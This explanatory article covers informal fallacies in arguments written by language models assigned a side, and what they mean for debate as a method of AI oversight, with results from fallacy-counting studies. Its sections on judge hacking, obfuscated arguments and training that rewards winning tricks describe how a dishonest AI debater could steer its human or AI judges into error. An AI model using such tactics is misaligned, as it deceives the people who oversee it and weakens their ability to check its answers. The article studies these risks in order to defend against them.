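# Fallacious persuasion by language models arguing assigned positions

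## What is an informal fallacy, and how does it differ from a false or a persuasive argument?

An informal fallacy is a reasoning error in an argument's content, relevance or use of evidence rather than in its logical form. Philosophers have catalogued such errors since Aristotle, mostly with human speakers in mind. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write arguments too, and will usually argue for whichever side a user assigns them, right or wrong. How often those arguments are fallacious, and whether the fallacious ones persuade anyone, matters for a proposal called debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do.

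Whether an argument is fallacious, whether its conclusion is false and whether it persuades are separate questions, though people confuse them in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* notes that many people use "fallacy" to mean a false but popular belief, while most scholars reserve the word for a deceptively bad argument. For example, the claim that silicon is the most abundant element in Earth's crust is false, since oxygen makes up about 46% of the crust by weight and silicon a little over a quarter. In popular usage the claim itself could be called a fallacy, but in the scholarly sense only an argument for it could be.

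### Formal and informal fallacies

An argument consists of premises, which are statements offered as reasons, and a conclusion they are meant to support. It is valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. A formal fallacy is an argument that is invalid because of its form alone, such as "If a rock contains quartz, it contains silicon; this rock contains silicon; so this rock contains quartz." A reader can see the fault without knowing any geology, because the same form can lead to the conclusion that a cat named Tibbles is a dog: if Tibbles is a dog, Tibbles is an animal; Tibbles is an animal; so Tibbles is a dog.

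Informal fallacies are harder to identify than formal ones because validity is a poor test for them. An argument that assumes its own conclusion is valid but proves nothing, and most good everyday arguments are invalid because their evidence makes the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more usable standard from the logicians Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, who call an argument cogent when its premises are acceptable to the audience, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. They define a fallacy as an argument of a common kind that fails at least one of these requirements. Because this definition doesn't mention intent, an evaluator can identify a fallacy in a model's text without deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

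### The types that experiments count

The silicon claim comes from *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models keep their correct answers when given fallacious arguments. Shen and colleagues had language models use ten different fallacies to argue against oxygen, mostly in favour of silicon. The table below condenses or adapts those ten arguments and adds invented ones for whataboutism and for the appeals to emotion and popularity. The definition of whataboutism follows *DeflectBench* (2026), and the other definitions draw on *Truth or Sophistry?* and *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (Mouchel, Paul and colleagues, 2025).

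| Type | The error | Example, arguing for silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty (or faulty) generalization | Concluding something about all or most cases from too little evidence | Sand is mostly silicon dioxide, so silicon must be the main element of the whole crust. |
| False cause | Asserting a causal link without evidence for it | Coal has lasted millions of years underground because the crust holds so little oxygen. |
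| Straw man | Refuting a distorted version of the opponent's position | People who say "oxygen" are counting the air, and the air isn't part of the crust. |
| Ad hominem | Attacking the person in place of the argument | The geologists who say "oxygen" haven't touched a rock in decades. |
| Red herring | Diverting attention to an irrelevant topic | Why argue over percentages when an asteroid could hit us? |
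| Whataboutism | Answering a claim by pointing to a separate wrongdoing | What about the years geologists spent mocking continental drift? |
| False dilemma | Offering two options when there are more | Either silicon comes first or a century of science is a fraud. |
| Slippery slope | Predicting an extreme outcome through steps that lack support | If schools teach "oxygen", engineers will misjudge their materials and bridges will fall. |
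| Equivocation | Using a key word in more than one sense | Abundant things stand on their own; the crust's oxygen is locked in minerals, so it isn't abundant. |
| Circular reasoning | Assuming the conclusion in order to prove it | Silicon is the most abundant element because it is the most vital, and it is the most vital because it is the most abundant. |
| Appeal to authority | Relying on an irrelevant or fake authority, or on authority in place of available evidence | A famous technology executive says it's silicon. |
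| Appeal to emotion | Working on the audience's feelings in order to win | If you love your children, you'll teach them "silicon". |
| Appeal to popularity | Treating wide belief as proof | Everybody says it's silicon. |

Studies name fallacies differently. Mouchel and colleagues, for instance, use "fallacy of extension" for a straw man, which is an attack on a caricature of the opponent's view. They use "fallacy of relevance" for material unrelated to the subject, which covers most red herrings.

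The sand argument has two errors. It generalizes from sand to the whole crust, most of which is not sand. It also treats silicon dioxide as if it were silicon. Each unit of silicon dioxide has one silicon atom, with an atomic weight of about 28, and two oxygen atoms, at about 16 each. Oxygen therefore makes up 32 parts in 60, or 53%, of the weight, so sand is evidence in favour of oxygen.

The argument equivocates on "abundant", which in the original question refers to a share of the crust's mass. It switches to another meaning, something like "found in pure form", which oxygen doesn't meet. Silicon doesn't meet it either, since nearly all the silicon in the crust is bound to oxygen. The argument is right that coal survives in the crust but wrong about why. Buried coal lasts because little oxygen gas reaches it and the oxygen inside minerals can't burn it, so coal can survive in a crust that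 is nearly half oxygen by mass.

### Why the label depends on context

A reader can't identify an informal fallacy by its pattern alone, because good arguments use the same patterns. In *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) showed that slippery slopes, circular arguments and arguments from ignorance ("nobody has disproved it, so it is true") have the same structure as arguments that people widely accept. The fault must therefore lie in the content of particular examples.

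The philosopher Douglas Walton offers one way to sort the good instances from the bad. He describes common patterns of argument as schemes, each of which supports its conclusion provisionally and comes with critical questions that can defeat the argument. In *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are* (Walton, 2010), the scheme for expert opinion has six critical questions and runs as follows: if a source is an expert in some field and asserts a claim within that field, the claim is plausibly true.

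- How credible is the source as an expert?
- Is the source an expert in the field to which the claim belongs?
- What did the source assert that implies the claim?
- Is the source personally trustworthy?
- Is the claim consistent with what other experts assert?
- Does the source's assertion rest on evidence?

A geochemist who says "oxygen", points to analyses of rock and has her colleagues' agreement passes all six questions. The technology executive fails the one about field. Walton adds that merely raising a doubt about credibility, field, content or evidence defeats the argument unless the arguer can answer it, but someone who doubts the expert's honesty or her agreement with other experts must give evidence for the doubt.

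To answer these questions, an evaluator often has to consult sources outside the text. One argument in Shen and colleagues cites a Dr. Helena Richter, chair of an "International Geological Union", whose team supposedly showed that silicon makes up 62% of the crust. Both the doctor and her finding are made up. She is described much like a real expert, and a judge who can't look her up has little evidence of the fabrication except the oddness of the claim.

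Walton's questions give reasons to accept or reject an argument but no measure of its strength. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, supply one from probability theory. They treat an argument as evidence *e* for a claim *C*, and ask how strongly someone should believe *C* after learning *e*. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

P(C | e) = P(e | C) × P(C) / [P(e | C) × P(C) + P(e | not C) × P(not C)]

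Here P(C) is the listener's degree of belief beforehand, and P(e | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. In an invented example, a listener thinks a claim about Earth's crust is as likely true as false, so P(C) is 0.5. A geochemist would assert the claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false, so her word raises the listener's belief to 0.95. A celebrity who repeats whatever she last heard would be equally likely to assert the claim whether or not it were true, so her word leaves the belief at 0.5. Both arguments have the form "she says so", but only the geochemist's gives the listener a reason to believe the claim.

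The strength of a slippery slope argument also depends on how bad the predicted outcome would be, so one with well-supported steps and a bad outcome is a sensible reason for caution. Hahn and Oaksford give a weak example, that banning private automatic weapons is a first step towards a communist state, which fails because the chain of events is so improbable. They find the warning that legalizing cocaine will increase heroin use more compelling than the same warning about cannabis, presumably because the link is more believable. If legalizing cannabis were equally likely to increase heroin use and the audience for reggae, only the increase in heroin use would be much of an argument against it.

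On the Bayesian account, people who start from different beliefs can reasonably disagree about how strong an argument is, and hence about whether to call it a fallacy. Labelling is also difficult in practice. When Mouchel and colleagues had three workers sort each of 200 arguments into one of 13 fallacy types or "not a fallacy", a majority chose the same answer in only 47% of cases. This is probably partly because the types overlap. One careful reader could file the sand argument under hasty generalization, while another could object to the shift from silicon dioxide to silicon. A single label can also cover different errors. Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz (2025), in *The Facts Speak for Themselves*, point out that datasets use "appeal to popularity" both for "Everybody says so, so it must be true" and for a question that merely plays on parents' wish for a safe neighbourhood. The first is a bad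 argument from majority opinion, while the second offers no argument. A fallacy rate, meaning the share of a model's arguments in which an evaluator finds at least one fallacy, therefore depends on the evaluator as well as the model.

### Fallacious, false and persuasive

A bad argument can also reach a true conclusion. Someone might argue that oxygen is the most abundant element in the crust because a handful of sand is more than half oxygen by weight. The premise is true of ordinary quartz sand and the conclusion is true of the crust, but the reasoning is the same hasty generalization as in the argument for silicon. The handful would have the same composition even if the rest of the crust were mostly iron.

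The quality of an argument's reasoning thus doesn't determine whether its conclusion is true. The table calls good reasoning "cogent" rather than the more familiar "sound" because logicians call an argument sound only if it is valid and has true premises, and such an argument can't have a false conclusion. Using "sound" would therefore leave the cell for good reasoning with a false conclusion empty by definition.

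| | True conclusion (oxygen) | False conclusion (silicon) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cogent argument** | Geochemists have analysed the common types of rock and weighted the results by how much of each the crust contains. Oxygen came out well ahead. | A reliable chemistry teacher misspeaks and says "silicon". Her pupil, who has no reason to doubt her, believes it. |
| **Fallacious argument** | This handful of sand is more than half oxygen, so oxygen must be the main element of the whole crust. | Sand is mostly silicon dioxide, so silicon must be the main element of the whole crust. |

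The pupil did nothing wrong, since she relied on a suitable expert and was unlucky. The person who argued from a handful of sand reached the right answer by luck. Finding a fallacy in an argument therefore refutes the argument but doesn't show that its conclusion is false. A model could have a high fallacy rate while defending true answers, and a careful model could defend a false answer using nothing worse than selective evidence.

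Persuasiveness is a third property, and any of the four arguments in the table might have it or lack it. A ten-year-old may find the sand argument more convincing than the geochemical one because she has been to a beach, but a geologist would not. Persuasion depends on the audience as well as the argument, so nobody can tell whether an argument is persuasive just by reading it.

Some theorists nevertheless build persuasiveness, or something close to it, into the definition. Walton holds that a fallacy must have a semblance of correctness. He explains the semblance by mental shortcuts such as "if it is an expert opinion, defer to it", which usually serve people well but skip the critical questions. Jackson's *Fallacies and heuristics* gives a related explanation, that people accept most of what they hear and start evaluating a claim only when they notice a sign of trouble. The argumentation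 theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, leave appearances out of the definition because appearances vary from person to person. An experiment on whether fallacies persuade has to leave them out too, because if an argument had to look convincing to count as a fallacy, the experiment would assume part of its result.

### Assigned positions, debate and consultancy

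Assigning a model a position means telling it which side to argue for. Mouchel and colleagues gave models a topic and a stance, in prompts such as "Generate a supporting argument for the topic: Cannabis should be legal." The resulting argument is weak evidence of what the model would answer if simply asked, because a model that answers "oxygen" to the question about the crust can still write a case for silicon on request. That question has a ground truth, an answer known to be correct, so researchers can score a judge's verdict as right or wrong. Whether cannabis should be legal has no such answer, so researchers can count the fallacies in an argument and see whether it changes anyone's mind, but they can't say whether the change was a mistake.

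In a debate, two models are assigned opposite answers to the same question. They take turns arguing, usually over several rounds, and can attack each other's arguments. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The judge may be a person or another model, and is usually less able or less informed than the debaters. Researchers propose debate as a way for people to oversee AI systems whose work they could not check unaided.

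Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one assigned answer. In many experiments, that answer is wrong about half the time. The judge reads the model's case, in some versions questions the model, and then decides which answer to believe. If the consultant cites sand as evidence for "silicon", the judge has to notice without help that sand is mostly oxygen. In a debate, the model assigned "oxygen" has a strong incentive to point this out.

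## Why does debate depend on judges who can see through bad arguments?

The case for debate depends on each debater's incentive to expose the other's errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a person who couldn't find the flaw in an answer, and so couldn't tell whether to reward it, might still recognise the flaw once another system pointed it out.

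### The 2018 argument

In the original game, unlike in most later experiments, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. A human judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The argument that such debaters would learn to be honest has four steps:

1. Only one debater can win, so each gains by exposing flaws in the other's case.
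2. A false claim is harder to defend than to refute, because an able opponent can find the point at which it breaks down.
3. When a debater exposes a flaw, the judge recognises it and rules accordingly.
4. Honesty is therefore the winning strategy, and training that rewards winning will produce honest debaters.

Irving and colleagues state the middle two steps as a single claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can establish whether it holds in a given setting. Separating the steps distinguishes what debaters can find from what judges do with it. The argument also depends on debaters having about equal ability, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Using the same model for both sides largely meets this requirement.

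A counting problem shows why lies can be hard to defend. Suppose a debater misstates how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and the judge can't count them. The debater must also split that total into a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. They keep halving the range in this way, and after about forty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

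Irving and colleagues generalise the example with a theorem. They replace the judge with a fast algorithm *H* that accepts or rejects a claim *q* after reading the moves x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The side defending *q* can force a win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

The debater has an opening move such that, whatever the opponent replies, it has a further move, and so on until the judge, *H*, accepts. With perfect play, debates of this kind can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a proposed solution without a debate can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found.

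The theorem offers limited reassurance about people because its proof chooses an *H* that suits the problem and is never misled. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) has a similarly conditional result. If a debate protocol reliably decides a type of question, the side arguing for the correct answer always has the larger expected payoff. This result doesn't establish whether human judges make a protocol reliable.

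The judge in the 2018 experiment was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one committed to the correct digit while the other committed to a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, and could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them. Given six random pixels, the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. With debate, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though the dishonest debater could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best.

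Even in a game without words, a liar playing to win found where this judge was weakest. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, whereas the judge's errors on random pixels were more scattered. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater couldn't point to the blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

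### Where fallacies break the argument

Suppose the debater arguing for silicon says that a famous technology executive agrees. The opponent can answer in one sentence that the executive has no expertise in geology. The flaw was easy to find and the opponent exposed it, so the debaters have done everything debate requires of them. But the judge may hear the objection, even accept it, and still lean towards silicon. Debate assumes that judges give exposed flaws their proper weight, and such a fallacy may keep them from doing so.

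Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if the opponent shows that even one of its points is misleading, since otherwise a liar could make more bad points than anyone has time to answer. They concede that judges may find this rule unintuitive. If a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and the opponent refutes the weaker one, the judge may still believe the other. They also worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. For example, a judge who has always assumed that the Earth's crust is mostly silicon may find every argument that it is mostly oxygen somewhat weak.

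A judge also can't simply count accusations of fallacy. An appeal to a geochemist looks much like an appeal to an executive, and a dishonest debater can object to both, so the judge has to check whether the objection is right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that adding a critic helped AI judges only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. Debate had no benefit when judges only noted that the critic disagreed.

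### A question for experiments on people

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that whether people are good enough judges is a question about psychology, which researchers should answer by running experiments with people. They described debate as an amplifier that could improve the verdicts of a judge who is biased but willing to change her mind, but worsen those of a judge who welcomes anything that confirms her bias, because the debaters would learn to supply it. If ordinary people find fallacious reasoning convincing, training would lead AI systems to use it.

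This suggests that debate works if judges' ability is above some threshold and fails if it is below. Irving and Askell call this an intuition and list ways it could be wrong. For example, the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them.

Language models in 2019 couldn't yet hold a proper debate, so researchers proposed experiments with people as the debaters. The experimenters should know the right answer, the wrong answer should be plausible, and the debaters should know more than the judge. The debaters also need practice, because an experiment with unskilled liars could find that honesty wins even though a skilled liar would have beaten it.

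In one informal trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who picked the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't know this and so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The trial is only an anecdote, but it shows that a correct rebuttal can also fail by addressing a confusion the judge doesn't have.

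Irving and Askell also asked whether researchers could select good judges, train them, or restrict debates to styles that people judge well. They compared the task to the discovery of "superforecasters", amateurs who predict world events unusually accurately and whose methods others can partly learn. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how a team at OpenAI took up this work later in 2019, looking for ways for a non-expert judge to get correct answers from experts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, still lists research problems inspired by Irving and Askell's 2019 paper.

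### Obfuscated arguments

A debater can also win with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither the judge nor the honest debater can easily locate. In an invented example, two debaters disagree about whether a 600-digit number is prime. A computer can quickly show that it isn't without finding any of its factors, which can be far harder. The judge can do long division but can't follow the quick test. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the possible factors into a thousand ranges and asserts that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false but can't say which, and the dishonest one needn't know either. Challenging a range at random will almost always fail.

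The prime-counting debate avoids this problem only because the 2018 theory assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always knows which half is wrong. Real debaters have limited computing power, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that natural ways of breaking a debate into smaller debates run into the same problem.

A better judge would help against the executive's endorsement, because the opponent has a good objection and the judge only needs to give it due weight. Even a perfect judge could not resolve the argument about the thousand ranges, because nobody has a specific objection to offer. Unlike fallacies that an opponent can name, obfuscated arguments therefore undermine the assumption that false claims are harder to defend than to refute.

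*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol for obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, so it doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then dispute one of those probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The protocol's guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions don't flip when the probabilities change slightly. It also requires the estimator to have a certain factor more computing power than the prover, which UK AISI lists as a limitation to overcome.

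The protocol still relies on judges to correctly answer the small questions at the end. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore treats good human input as a separate requirement from a solution to obfuscated arguments.

### What a reward for winning encourages

A small calculation illustrates how the effect of fallacies on training depends on who uses them. Suppose the honest side wins with probability 0.5 + *a* when neither debater uses a trick, where *a* measures how far the debate favours the truth. A trick raises its user's probability of winning by *s*. The table sets *s* at 0.09, close to the 8.6-point shift that *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports for debates about detective stories.

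| Who uses the trick | Honest side's chance of winning | Better judge (*a* = 0.15) | Weaker judge (*a* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.5 + *a* | 65% | 55% |
| Only the dishonest side | 0.5 + *a* − *s* | 56% | 46% |
| Only the honest side | 0.5 + *a* + *s* | 74% | 64% |
| Both sides | 0.5 + *a* | 65% | 55% |

When only the dishonest side uses the trick, its win rate rises by nine percentage points, so rewarding wins reinforces the trick with either judge. With the weaker judge, it wins 54% of the time. A model that could choose its own answer would learn to prefer false ones, as long as its honest opponents avoided the trick. This happens whenever *s* is larger than *a*.

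When only the honest side uses a fallacious technique, verdicts become more accurate, so the accuracy figures look good even though training has reinforced a technique that works just as well for a falsehood. The same model may have to argue the false side of the next question.

When both debaters use the trick, the effects cancel and accuracy returns to where it started. A debater who stops using it while its opponent continues loses nine points. Because the trick helps whatever the opponent does, a reward for winning pushes both debaters towards using it, and you couldn't tell from accuracy alone that they had. In practice accuracy might well fall too, because debaters usually have a word limit and tricks leave less room for evidence, which would make *a* smaller.

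Here *s* is the effect the trick still has after the opponent has had a chance to expose it. If judges reliably punish exposed tricks, *s* is negative and a reward for winning trains both debaters to avoid them, as the 2018 argument requires. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once an opponent has exposed it, even if the verdict then doesn't settle the original question. It is unclear whether judges can do this when the trick has worked on them.

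### Judge hacking

The calculation assumes that a trick helps either side equally, but many of a judge's errors favour one side. A judge who thinks that sand is mostly silicon will err towards "silicon" every time, which doesn't help the debater arguing for oxygen. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, analysed such errors with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of being right. In the talk abstract *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris explains that debaters can steer their arguments towards the judge's blind spots.

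In a recursive debate, the debaters break a question into smaller ones until they reach one that the judge can answer. Suppose a judge answers 9,900 out of 10,000 ordinary small questions correctly and always gets the other 100 wrong. If the debate ended on a random question, she would err 1% of the time. But a false conclusion needs only one false step, and a dishonest debater can build its argument so that the false step is among those 100. The honest debater then loses even after challenging the right step. The judge could therefore be wrong in nearly every debate when one debater is a skilled liar.

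UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) had raised this possibility a year earlier, warning that trained debaters may concentrate on strange questions that people seldom meet and often get wrong. As a partial remedy, it proposes letting the opponent overrule the judge on a small fraction of questions. A claim would then win only if some argument for it survived errors on any such fraction. This protects against errors only up to the chosen fraction, measured over some known range of questions. A commenter on the post asked how anyone could verify the judges' error rate on questions whose answers nobody knows. One suggestion was to raise the fraction until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly, but this bases the safety margin on how much overruling debate can tolerate rather than on how much safety requires.

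### Why juries might help

Voudouris proposes a different partial remedy, debate-by-jury, in which several people judge the same debate. A debater who has found one juror's blind spot may still fail to persuade the others. The argument depends on the jurors' errors being relatively uncorrelated. If each of seven jurors is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority vote is right 71% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the jury is right 60% of the time, no better than a single juror.

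Shared biases can also make a jury worse than a single judge. If a common misconception leaves each of seven jurors with a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority will be right only 29% of the time, even if their remaining errors are independent. These figures follow from Condorcet's jury theorem, and Irving and Askell had noted that under this theorem majority voting strengthens both good and bad judgment. Debaters who can choose where the argument leads will prefer questions on which voting makes the jury less accurate.

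A diverse jury helps only if its members make different errors. Seven jurors from seven countries will not correct one another about sand if none of them remembers any chemistry. All the jurors also read the same transcript, so training a model to win over juries rewards arguments that exploit mistakes most people share. AI judges may be especially unlikely to make independent errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested models at marking answers right or wrong. The best of ten three-judge juries scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

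Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, have since tested panels of human and AI judges, with mixed results. Their debaters argued fixed statements, so they couldn't search for the claims a panel was most likely to misjudge. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that such tests measure how panels do on average. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial to know how panels do in the worst case a debater can bring about.

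## How often do models commit fallacies when given a side to argue, and which ones?

The most detailed counts of fallacies that models commit without being asked to come from Mouchel and colleagues, who found a fallacy in 21% to 55% of short arguments, depending on the model. They tested models from 2023 and relied on another model to spot the fallacies, which it didn't always do well. Later studies cover models that argue with one another and models that answer personal attacks, but nobody appears to have published a count for current models in full-length debates.

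### Rates and types in short arguments

Mouchel and colleagues asked ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama-2 7B, to argue an assigned stance on each of 100 topics. GPT-4, a stronger model, then labeled each argument with one of 13 fallacy types or "None". It found fallacies in 21% of ChatGPT's arguments, 38% of Mistral's and 55% of Llama-2's.

They then repeated the test with a warning in the prompt that defined a logical fallacy, gave two examples and told the model to avoid fallacies. The rates fell to 14%, 18% and 21%. In another variant, they gave Llama-2 relevant Wikipedia passages along with the topic. The table shows how many arguments out of 100 had each fallacy, first without the warning and then with it.

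| Fallacy | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama-2 | Llama-2 with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 3 → 0 | 21 → 2 | 29 → 5 | 12 → 5 |
| Faulty generalization | 9 → 6 | 10 → 8 | 13 → 9 | 12 → 8 |
| False cause | 4 → 3 | 4 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 5 → 3 |
| False dilemma | 2 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 3 → 1 |
| Appeal to emotion | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| Irrelevance | 0 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 3 → 1 |
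| Error of logical form | 2 → 1 | 0 → 2 | 6 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| **Any fallacy** | **21 → 14** | **38 → 18** | **55 → 21** | **37 → 19** |

Circular reasoning accounts for most of the difference between the models. Mouchel and colleagues illustrate it with the argument that AI harms employment because it is bad for the job market. Llama-2 reasoned in circles in 29 arguments out of 100 and ChatGPT in three. The warning nearly eliminated circular reasoning, which accounts for 24 of Llama-2's 34 points of improvement and 19 of Mistral's 20. The Wikipedia passages also helped mainly by reducing circularity, perhaps because they gave the model material for its arguments.

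The warning was less effective against faulty generalization, ChatGPT's most common fallacy, reducing it by only two to four points in any model. This fallacy may also matter more for debate, because a circular argument gives the judge no new reason to believe anything, whereas a faulty generalization often starts from a true fact and can mislead a judge who doesn't know the other facts.

With only 100 arguments, ChatGPT's underlying fallacy rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%, so its improvement after the warning may be due to chance. The improvements in Mistral and Llama-2 are too large for chance to explain.

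No ad hominem arguments appear in the table, and in a larger test with 400 topics their rate was at most 0.5% for any version of Llama-2 or Mistral. But they make up 12.3% of LOGIC, a public collection of fallacies from websites. LOGIC may be a poor guide to how often each fallacy occurs in real life, although Mouchel and colleagues treat it as one. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (Jeong, Jang and Park, 2025) classifies it as educational material, which may favour fallacies that make good textbook examples. The task also gave models little occasion for personal attacks or straw men, since they had a topic but no opponent, and GPT-4 found no straw men.

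It is hard to say whether 21% is high, because Mouchel and colleagues report no fallacy rate for the human-written arguments they used to train their models. They assumed these arguments had no fallacies, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. One of the arguments supports legalizing cannabis on the grounds that making marijuana more available isn't a bad thing, which comes close to restating the conclusion.

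### Training a model to avoid fallacies

Mouchel and colleagues suspected that models argue badly because they don't understand fallacies, so they developed a training method called fallacy-informed preference optimization (FIPO). It works as follows:

1. The model learns to imitate 1,968 short human-written arguments, each with a topic and a stance.
2. For each of these, ChatGPT writes four fallacious arguments on the same topic and for the same side. This produces 7,872 pairs of a human argument and a fallacious one. The mix of fallacies follows LOGIC, so 18% are faulty generalizations and only 2% are equivocations.
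3. The model learns to prefer the human argument in each pair, using an existing method called contrastive preference optimization (CPO).
4. At the same time, an extra layer learns to classify each argument as one of the 13 fallacies or as none of them. It works from the same internal state that the model uses to write, so training the layer changes the writing too.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. FIPO's loss adds a classification penalty to the one for CPO:

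L(FIPO) = L(CPO) + λ × L(CLF)

L(CPO) = −E[log σ(β log π(y⁺) − β log π(y⁻)) + log π(y⁺)]

L(CLF) = −E[w₀ log P₀(y⁺) + wₖ log Pₖ(y⁻)]

In these formulas, y⁺ is the human argument, y⁻ is the fallacious one and E is the average over all pairs. The model assigns an argument y the probability π(y), given the topic and stance. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the first part of L(CPO) shrinks as π(y⁺) rises relative to π(y⁻). The constant β, set at 0.1, controls how strongly the gap between these probabilities counts. The other part, log π(y⁺), keeps the model close to the human arguments.

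In the classification penalty, Pₖ(y) is the probability that the extra layer assigns to fallacy type *k*, with type 0 meaning "not a fallacy". The weight wₖ is that type's share of the fallacious examples, and w₀ equals the smallest of these shares. If the layer assigns the correct type a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.18 × 0.69, or about 0.125, for a faulty generalization, but only 0.014 for an equivocation. Classifying the generalization correctly therefore reduces the penalty nine times as much.

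The constant λ sets the overall weight of the classification penalty. Mouchel and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and settled on 0.3. Higher values reduced fallacies but made the arguments worse in other ways.

The next table compares Llama-2 models trained with FIPO, with imitation alone, and with four existing preference training methods: CPO, direct preference optimization (DPO), proximal policy optimization (PPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). The first three columns of figures cover 400 topics from the same dataset as the training arguments. The last three cover 100 topics from Debatepedia, an online collection of debates that the models hadn't trained on. All figures are percentages of arguments.

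| Training | Faulty generalization | Other fallacies | Total | Faulty generalization (Debatepedia) | Other fallacies (Debatepedia) | Total (Debatepedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.5 | 7 | 34.5 | 17 | 41 | 58 |
| DPO | 21 | 10 | 31 | 20 | 41 | 61 |
| PPO | 17.5 | 8.5 | 26 | 17 | 35 | 52 |
| CPO | 19.25 | 8.75 | 28 | 24 | 39 | 63 |
| KTO | 21 | 6.75 | 27.75 | 17 | 27 | 44 |
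| FIPO | 7 | 10 | 17 | 18 | 27 | 45 |

FIPO halved the fallacy rate on familiar topics, from 34.5% to 17%. The whole improvement came from fewer faulty generalizations, the type with the largest weight, while the other types together became slightly more common. In Mistral, FIPO reduced the rate from 32.5% to 19.5%, again because of fewer faulty generalizations.

The results on Debatepedia are less encouraging: the model trained only to imitate human arguments committed fallacies 58% of the time, with far more irrelevant arguments and appeals to emotion than on familiar topics. Mouchel and colleagues don't establish why. FIPO reduced the total to 45%, but what it had learned about avoiding generalizations didn't carry over. Irrelevant arguments fell from 12% to none, while appeals to emotion rose from 7% to 12%. KTO did just as well without FIPO's extra layer, though FIPO beat CPO, the method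 it builds on, by 18 points.

When Mouchel and colleagues removed the weights, the fallacy rate on familiar topics was 29% rather than 17%. Training on equal numbers of each fallacy gave 37.5%, but that version had only 2,522 pairs, so the smaller dataset may partly explain the higher rate.

Prompting Llama-2 to avoid fallacies worked nearly as well as this training. Llama-2 without the training had a fallacy rate of 21% when prompted this way, compared with 17% for FIPO without such a prompt. The comparison is rough because the tests used different numbers of topics, but it suggests that Llama-2 could already avoid many of its fallacies and didn't do so by default.

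Avoiding fallacies didn't make the arguments look worse, at least to crowd workers, who preferred FIPO's arguments in 46% of comparisons and the imitation-only model's in 23%, with the rest tied. But their instructions were to pick the argument that addressed the topic and stance most clearly, not the one more likely to change someone's mind.

### How reliable are the labels?

All these rates depend on GPT-4's ability to recognize a fallacy. To check it, Mouchel and colleagues showed crowd workers an argument with GPT-4's label and asked whether they agreed. Three workers judged each argument, and the majority agreed with the label 95.5% of the time. But it is easy to accept a plausible label supplied by someone else. When workers had to choose labels themselves, a majority chose the same one less than half the time.

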